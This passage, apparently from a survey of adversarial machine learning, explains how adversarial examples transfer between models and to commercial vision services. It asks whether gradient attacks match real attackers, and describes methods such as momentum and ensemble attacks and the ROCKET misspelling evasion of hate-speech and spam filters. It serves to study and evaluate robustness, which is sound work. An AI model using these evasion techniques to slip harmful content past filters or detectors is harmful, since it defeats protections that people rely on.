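
The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples shows how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Run on the network itself | Run on its twin |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% |

The last of the three attacks was the most effective when run directly but transferred the worst. An attack with many steps can exploit details of the substitute model's loss that the target model does not share.

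For example, suppose an attacker can change one pixel by any δ from 0 to 1. The target's loss equals δ, and it makes an error when the loss exceeds 0.7. The substitute has the same loss and threshold, except for a narrow bump between 0.33 and 0.57 that raises its loss to 1.05 at δ = 0.45. FGSM jumps to δ = 1 and fools both models. An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 climbs from 0 to 0.5, where the substitute's loss is falling, and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.5. Both points fool the substitute but not the target, whose loss is at most 0.5.

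Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones on ImageNet, and recommended single-step attacks against models the attacker cannot inspect. This does not always hold, because between two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture and ordinary training, single-step FGSM examples made on one reduced the other's accuracy to 21.3%, while multi-step PGD examples reduced it to 0.0%.

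For the MNIST network trained on PGD examples, the stronger attack depended on the substitute. With a substitute of the same design, the network's accuracy was 96.0% on PGD examples and 96.8% on FGSM examples. With a substitute of a different design, it was 96.4% on PGD examples and 95.4% on FGSM examples. PGD's extra steps may therefore strengthen the attack when the substitute closely resembles the target and weaken it otherwise. But the networks that Kurakin and colleagues compared were also fairly similar, so resemblance is probably not the only factor.

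### Momentum

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) aims to combine the strength of an iterative attack with the transferability of FGSM. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The constant μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Dividing each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method is an ordinary iterative attack.

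In the one-pixel example with μ = 1, the attack has a running total of 5 when it reaches δ = 0.5. The falling slope there reduces the total to 4, which is still positive, so the attack moves on to 0.6. It then passes the bump and continues to δ = 1, where both models are wrong. With many pixels, momentum also stops a brief change in the gradient from reversing the attack's direction.

In the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the team that won both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks used momentum to attack several models at once. Researchers are still refining the attack's update rule. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes the better transfer of momentum attacks between models to their more stable direction.

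### Ensembles and targeted attacks

Making another model give a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) is much harder than making it give any wrong answer (an untargeted one). In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label on another model. They got many targeted examples to transfer by attacking several models at once (an ensemble). The method also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose workings they could not see.

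If pᵢ is the probability that model i gives the chosen wrong label, and αᵢ is the model's weight in the group, the attack minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ‖x′ − x‖

where x′ is the altered image and λ sets the penalty for large changes. With two equally weighted models, an image that gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a first term of 0.69. An image that gets 0.7 from both has a first term of 0.36, so the attack prefers it. A perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

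*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) made adversarial examples on an ensemble of four ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Its best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, without using any information about the defences. Those defences were therefore weak against transferred examples, but the 82% rate may not apply to other defences, such as PGD training.

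Ensembles work much less well as a *defence*. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST. This ensemble misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made against just one.

### Does transfer need the same training data?

Many experiments train the substitute and the target on the same images, which few attackers could do. Mądry and colleagues gave the substitute the same design and training as the target because this was likely the worst case for the defender. Demontis and colleagues used separate training sets, but drew both from the same collection of digits.

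*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used substitutes trained on ImageNet to attack targets trained on other datasets with different classes. With four substitutes and a budget of 10 brightness levels, its basic attack reduced accuracy to 21.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, but only to 85.9% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. CIFAR-100 is harder to classify even without an attack, so not all of this gap comes from transfer. The attack may also transfer poorly to SVHN because the substitutes were trained on photographs of objects rather than digits.

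### Transfer to commercial services

Mao and colleagues tested four commercial services in 2022. They combined nine attacks with various substitute models and training methods to get 180 settings, and made 36,000 altered images for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification. The first two columns of figures below show averages for object recognition with ResNets (a common type of image network) as substitutes.

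| Service | Correct label missing | Substitute's wrong label returned | Correct label missing after random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

These rates are far below the near-total success between CIFAR-10 twins, but attacks on commercial services are also harder to score. The services return several labels from a much larger list. AWS, for instance, labelled a handwritten zero "Text" and scored a picture of a baseball higher for "Sports" than for "Baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore matched the labels by hand and ignored those with low scores. They counted an image as an error whenever the correct label was missing, so the rates may include images that the service would have got wrong without any attack. The services have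 probably changed since 2022, and Mao and colleagues discourage using the figures to rank them.

Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted transfer works in practice, contrary to Liu and colleagues' finding, because the substitute's wrong label appeared at a rate significantly above zero. This test is weak because the label could appear alongside the correct one, and an unaltered image might sometimes produce it too.

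FGSM did better than PGD on these services. It raised the error rate for objects by about 7 percentage points more than PGD did when the substitute models were ResNets, and by about 15 points more when they were VGG networks.

The last column of the table suggests that part of this advantage comes from making larger changes. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the substitute. These changes used no gradients, but they caused more errors than many of the attacks with the same L-infinity budget. The Euclidean length of a perturbation, which combines the changes to all pixels, had a correlation of over 0.8 with the error rate. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can change many pixels by less.

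Two attacks with the same ε can change an image by very different amounts, so comparing their transfer rates is misleading. A fairer test would use perturbations of equal Euclidean length and include random noise of that length that had not been selected by testing it on a substitute model.

The effect of the choice of substitute was also less predictable than earlier work suggested. Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple, strongly regularised substitutes, because their loss is smoother and varies less with the training data. In Mao and colleagues' tests on objects, adversarial examples made on a 16-layer VGG network transferred better than those made on versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers. These findings are compatible, since a network with more layers doesn't necessarily have a rougher loss. A substitute can also be too simple for the task. The two-layer network Demontis and colleagues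 used was only about 15% accurate on Mao and colleagues' ten classes of objects.

### Transferred examples as a test of robustness

Low transfer success is not evidence that a model would withstand a direct attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 79.7% accuracy on images made with a PGD-trained copy, but only 4.1% under direct PGD. Even a company that keeps its model secret can't rely on low transfer success, because an attacker may find a better substitute model or combine several.

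A transferred example that fools the target counts against it, provided that the example stays within the budget and keeps its correct label. Testers can therefore add transferred examples to a direct attack to look for errors it missed, which they sometimes reveal. For example, direct FGSM caused a 17.9% error rate on the network Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, but examples made on the original network caused 19.6%.

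Reusing a saved collection of adversarial texts made on an older model avoids the many queries needed to run TextFooler afresh, but it can also overstate the new model's robustness. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy would have been about 90% on the reused texts, compared with 14% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

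## Do these attacks resemble what real attackers do?

These attacks mostly do not resemble what real attackers do. Known attackers crop pirated videos, misspell words in spam and build phishing pages from scratch. Researchers who looked for attackers using gradients found none. FGSM and PGD assume an attacker who can read the model's parameters but may make only tiny changes to a given image, whereas most real attackers know little about the model and can change almost anything.

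### Who needs an imperceptible change?

The standard image test gives the attacker a random picture and allows only small changes to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face those limits, and sorted attackers by what each could submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
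|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

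People who watch a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, so they don't mind a cropped picture. Video pirates have also filmed a television screen to get past copyright filters. A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image has no original picture to stay close to, and designs the whole image to avoid detection.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker, for example by making an attack deniable or delaying its discovery. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different image.

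"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) examines the examples that papers on defences used as motivation. The best known is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over takes less effort, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras gains little from a subtly altered number plate if a person reviews the photographs. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would prevent both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

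In the simplest attack on their list, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake. Adversarial training can make this easier because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered photographs when trained on clean images and 12.7% when trained against PGD.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, dissented from part of this argument. How easily an attacker can find an error may matter more than how common such errors are. FGSM produces a single altered image from each original, a vanishingly small part of all possible images, yet that image fools most undefended models. Goodfellow therefore suggests choosing a model according to how often it will face attacks. If a share p of the inputs are PGD attacks at the usual budget, the two CIFAR-10 networks are equally accurate when

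95.2(1 − p) + 3.5p = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

which gives p ≈ 0.16. The PGD-trained network is the better choice only if more than about 16% of its inputs are attacks of this kind. That share would be lower if an error under attack cost more than an ordinary one.

### Evidence from industry

Companies' records contain many evasion attempts but little evidence that attackers used gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues combined the experience of researchers and security companies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

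Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

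This sample could have missed some gradient-based attacks. A page that made the detector confident in the wrong answer would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts. A finished page also doesn't show how its designer chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their second case, Facebook's spam detection, shows why the usual attacks would be hard to use. Several layers of checks stand between a spammer and publication, and only some use machine learning. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result also arrives after a delay and reflects several layers, so the spammer can't tell which change made a difference. TextFooler would get neither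 the confidence scores nor the number of queries it needs, which averaged 166 to alter one short film review.

The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. Counting queries therefore leaves out the time people spend designing an attack, which is a large part of the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

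Practitioners mostly treat these attacks as a low priority. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a security analyst whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Asked to choose the one attack that concerned them most, two respondents chose adversarial examples and none chose physical-world adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote an economic reason from the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, not finding an adversarial example.

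Low concern among practitioners is weak evidence that the attacks are rare, since many of them would not notice one. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found that most of the practitioners interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems. It also found evidence of semi-automated fraud against such systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than other security incidents. This is consistent with the claim in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) that they are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

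Published lists of "real-world" attacks need checking too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker would want.

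### Spam that only has to get through

Text attacks such as TextFooler impose a different unnecessary limit by trying to keep sentences natural. Someone posting abuse only needs to get past the filter and be understood. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that security research should prioritise those two goals and a low number of queries over small changes and good grammar. It also objects to the usual test data, such as film reviews, because nobody needs to get a film review past a sentiment classifier.

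The ROCKET attack imitates what people do on social media. It needs only the filter's decision, not its confidence. It first adds words that are common in harmless texts to the beginning or end of the message. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or a stray character, deletes a letter, swaps two letters or substitutes a similar character, so "foolish" might become "foo lish" or "foo1ish". It repeats this until the filter accepts the message or the attack reaches its limit.

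Chen and colleagues compared ROCKET with earlier attacks on five kinds of detector. BERT-Attack, like BAE, uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

| Detector | TextFooler's success | BERT-Attack's success | ROCKET's success | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3,967 | 300 |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 1,625 | 219 |
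| Hate speech | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% | 139 | 19 |
| Spam email | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4,336 | 60 |
| Sensitive information | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 141 | 21 |

ROCKET beat TextFooler on every task. It succeeded less often than BERT-Attack on three of the five tasks but needed far fewer queries on all five. DeepWordBug, an older misspelling attack, did better than ROCKET on hate speech, with a success rate of 85.4%. None of the attacks had much success against the spam filter, although spam is a standard example of a real threat.

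TextFooler's results here are far below its 86.7% success rate against BERT on film reviews. Differences in models and settings may explain part of the gap, but a score on film reviews is a poor guide to how a hate-speech filter would do.

Some attackers do benefit from natural-looking text. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and a reader may delete an odd-looking phishing email even if it gets past the filter. But TextFooler is not ideal even for these attackers, because they need to keep their message intact, and the readers Morris and colleagues surveyed were on average unsure whether its replacements preserve the meaning.

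### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see

A person would barely notice a picture shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift can be a large change in the L-infinity norm. A pixel at the edge of a handwritten digit may turn from black to white, a change of 1, when the MNIST budget is 0.3. An attacker can stay within that budget and still cover the whole background with grey speckles, which anyone would notice.

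Other norms have the same weakness. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an older demonstration in which several images are the same Euclidean distance from an original, but some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Raising the perturbation budget does not help, because it allows obvious changes along with the subtle ones that the smaller budget excluded.

A change can also be small under one norm and large under another. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 is within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but the change has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Turning one black pixel white has a Euclidean length of only 1 but exceeds the L-infinity budget. Training a network against changes within that budget therefore doesn't include single-pixel changes this large.

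Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in the paper that introduced it. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount, but left the digit and every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained readable. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the network and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

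The network's thresholding of dark pixels probably explains part of this failure, since thresholding gives no protection when the attacker can turn black into white. The 89.3% was a fair estimate of robustness within the budget, but it did not measure robustness outside that budget.

### Printed pictures and road signs

An attacker in the physical world can't set individual pixel values, because the classifier's input comes from a camera. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. When FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, the classifier got about two thirds of the photographs wrong. The finer changes made by iterative attacks were less likely to survive being printed and photographed.

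Such changes can be fragile. Hammel's slides on these attacks show an altered picture of a 50 speed-limit sign. A classifier mistakes the altered file for a stop sign with 97.6% confidence, but recognises the speed limit with 99.9% confidence when given a smartphone photograph of the same altered picture. The slides conclude that these attacks need access to the model and an input that is correct to the last bit. This was a demonstration on a road sign, not a measurement over many pictures, so it does not contradict the earlier result.

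An attacker can prepare for the camera by looking for a perturbation that works on average over many conditions:

maximise E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ] over δ

where t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting. This is the same averaging that defeats defences with random components. Researchers have used it to make printed objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, so a camera is no reliable protection.

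Perturbations usually have to be larger to work on physical objects. Hammel recommends bigger stickers to withstand camera noise, and Gilmer and colleagues describe the altered stop signs in one well-known experiment as far from subtle. An attacker making such a visible change could just as well cover the sign with a picture of a different one.

### Data in which many changes are impossible

An attack on tabular data can produce an input that could not exist, whereas any combination of pixel values is an image. Suppose an intrusion detector describes a network connection by its number of packets, its total bytes and its average packet size. A real connection might have 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500. FGSM treats the three numbers as independent and might return 11 packets, 4,900 bytes and an average of 520. No connection can have these values, because 4,900 bytes divided among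 11 packets gives an average of about 445.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives this as one reason why gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors. Another is that outsiders cannot read the detector's gradients, or send it queries and see the answers. The paper considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, a more practical threat. It also considers most defences against gradient attacks to offer little in this field for the resources they require.

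Malware writers face a different constraint, since the altered program must still run. As long as it does, they can change it far more than a small perturbation budget would allow. Gilmer and colleagues note that some already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it.

Some researchers restrict what the standard attacks can change. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, ran FGSM and PGD on a small neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default. The attacks could not alter fixed facts such as date of birth, and had to keep each value within a valid range. They could change each value by at most 0.05 standard deviations. If incomes had a standard deviation of $40,000, the attacks could change an income by up to $2,000.

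The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random one who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC | Accuracy | Expected loss (notional units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.735 | 81.3% | 15,071 |
| FGSM | 0.658 | 75.6% | 15,833 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.658 | 74.3% | 15,841 |

PGD raised the expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss depends on each borrower's probability of default. If those probabilities are the model's own predictions, as seems likely, the rise is an error in the bank's forecast, not additional money lost.

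Baviskar's attacker still differs considerably from a real one. The limits apply to each value separately, so a payment history can contradict itself. Because any error raises the model's loss, the attack makes good borrowers look risky as well as risky ones look good, but no applicant would want to appear more likely to default. Applicants also usually cannot inspect a bank's model.

Adversarial training helped less than Baviskar's summary suggests. It raised AUROC under PGD from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering only about a tenth of the loss from the attack. It improved calibration much more, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03.

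Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects a model against realistic ones in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. On some tasks, it worked as well as training on realistic examples, but on others it gave only limited protection. A tester therefore has to check for each task whether robustness to unrealistic examples carries over to realistic ones.

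### The case for simplified tests

Defenders of the standard tests can accept nearly all of this evidence, because they don't claim that FGSM or PGD imitates a typical attacker. *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes using such attacks to study an unsolved research problem from using them to model real threats. It adds that machine learning experts usually know the difference, while journalists and policymakers often miss it.

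One argument is that security testing should assume the worst. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out a future attacker with more skill and resources. A defence that depends on keeping the model secret may fail as soon as someone copies it. Attackers without the model can also make adversarial examples using a substitute model, though their success varies widely.

Gradients may also just reduce the number of tries it takes to find errors that a patient attacker would find without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses GCG, an attack that computes gradients to choose which parts of an input to change, then tries several candidates and keeps the best. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same procedure but choose the candidates at random.

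This is a good argument for giving the tester full knowledge of the model, as PGD does, but it does not justify PGD's small budget, which favours the defender by limiting how much the attacker can change the input. The MNIST network that withstood four years of specialised attacks within its budget failed when a random line was added to the image.

Another argument is that a fixed, simple problem makes progress measurable. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44% for the 2017 network to 75% for the current leader, a rise nobody could have measured if each team had chosen its own realistic attacker. Even Gilmer and colleagues agree that clear, quantifiable rules encouraged researchers to build on one another's work.

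But they also recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small pixel changes to be a toy problem, and hoped its solution would also work on other problems. By 2018 the best solutions, such as PGD training, optimized the robustness measure directly and seemed not to carry over to other kinds of attack. The later gains on CIFAR-10 were measured with the same limit on pixel changes, so they do not show whether this has changed.

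The last argument is that a model that fails the simple problem is unlikely to pass a harder one. For images this is close to a logical truth. Suppose attacker B can make every change attacker A can, and others, and knows at least as much about the model. Then the model's accuracy against the best possible B cannot be higher than its accuracy against the best possible A. For example, an image classifier that PGD breaks with changes of 8/255 would also fail against an equally informed attacker who could make those changes and crop the picture.

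A model can fail a standard attack without being vulnerable in use. A real attacker usually knows less about the model than PGD requires, and may never find the errors that PGD finds. In tabular data, many of the standard attack's changes are impossible for a real attacker. Even for images, passing a simple test does not show that a model would pass a harder one.

The standard tests are therefore much better at exposing weak models than at certifying safe ones. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it is unclear how the tests' threat model applies to deployed systems. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing instead on kinds of change that were absent from the model's training, such as lines or altered backgrounds. The results would be less precise than a worst-case score but easier to measure reliably, and a model that had only learned to resist one attack would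 score lower.

For a system already in use, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend a threat model that covers the whole system, including the checks around the classifier, and the time and money an attack would take. They see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since these are the most common. Gilmer and colleagues give an early example from email. Designers had noticed that spammers were misspelling the words that filters looked for, so they built a filter that recognised the misspellings. It stopped that trick, though a determined attacker could still have beaten it.
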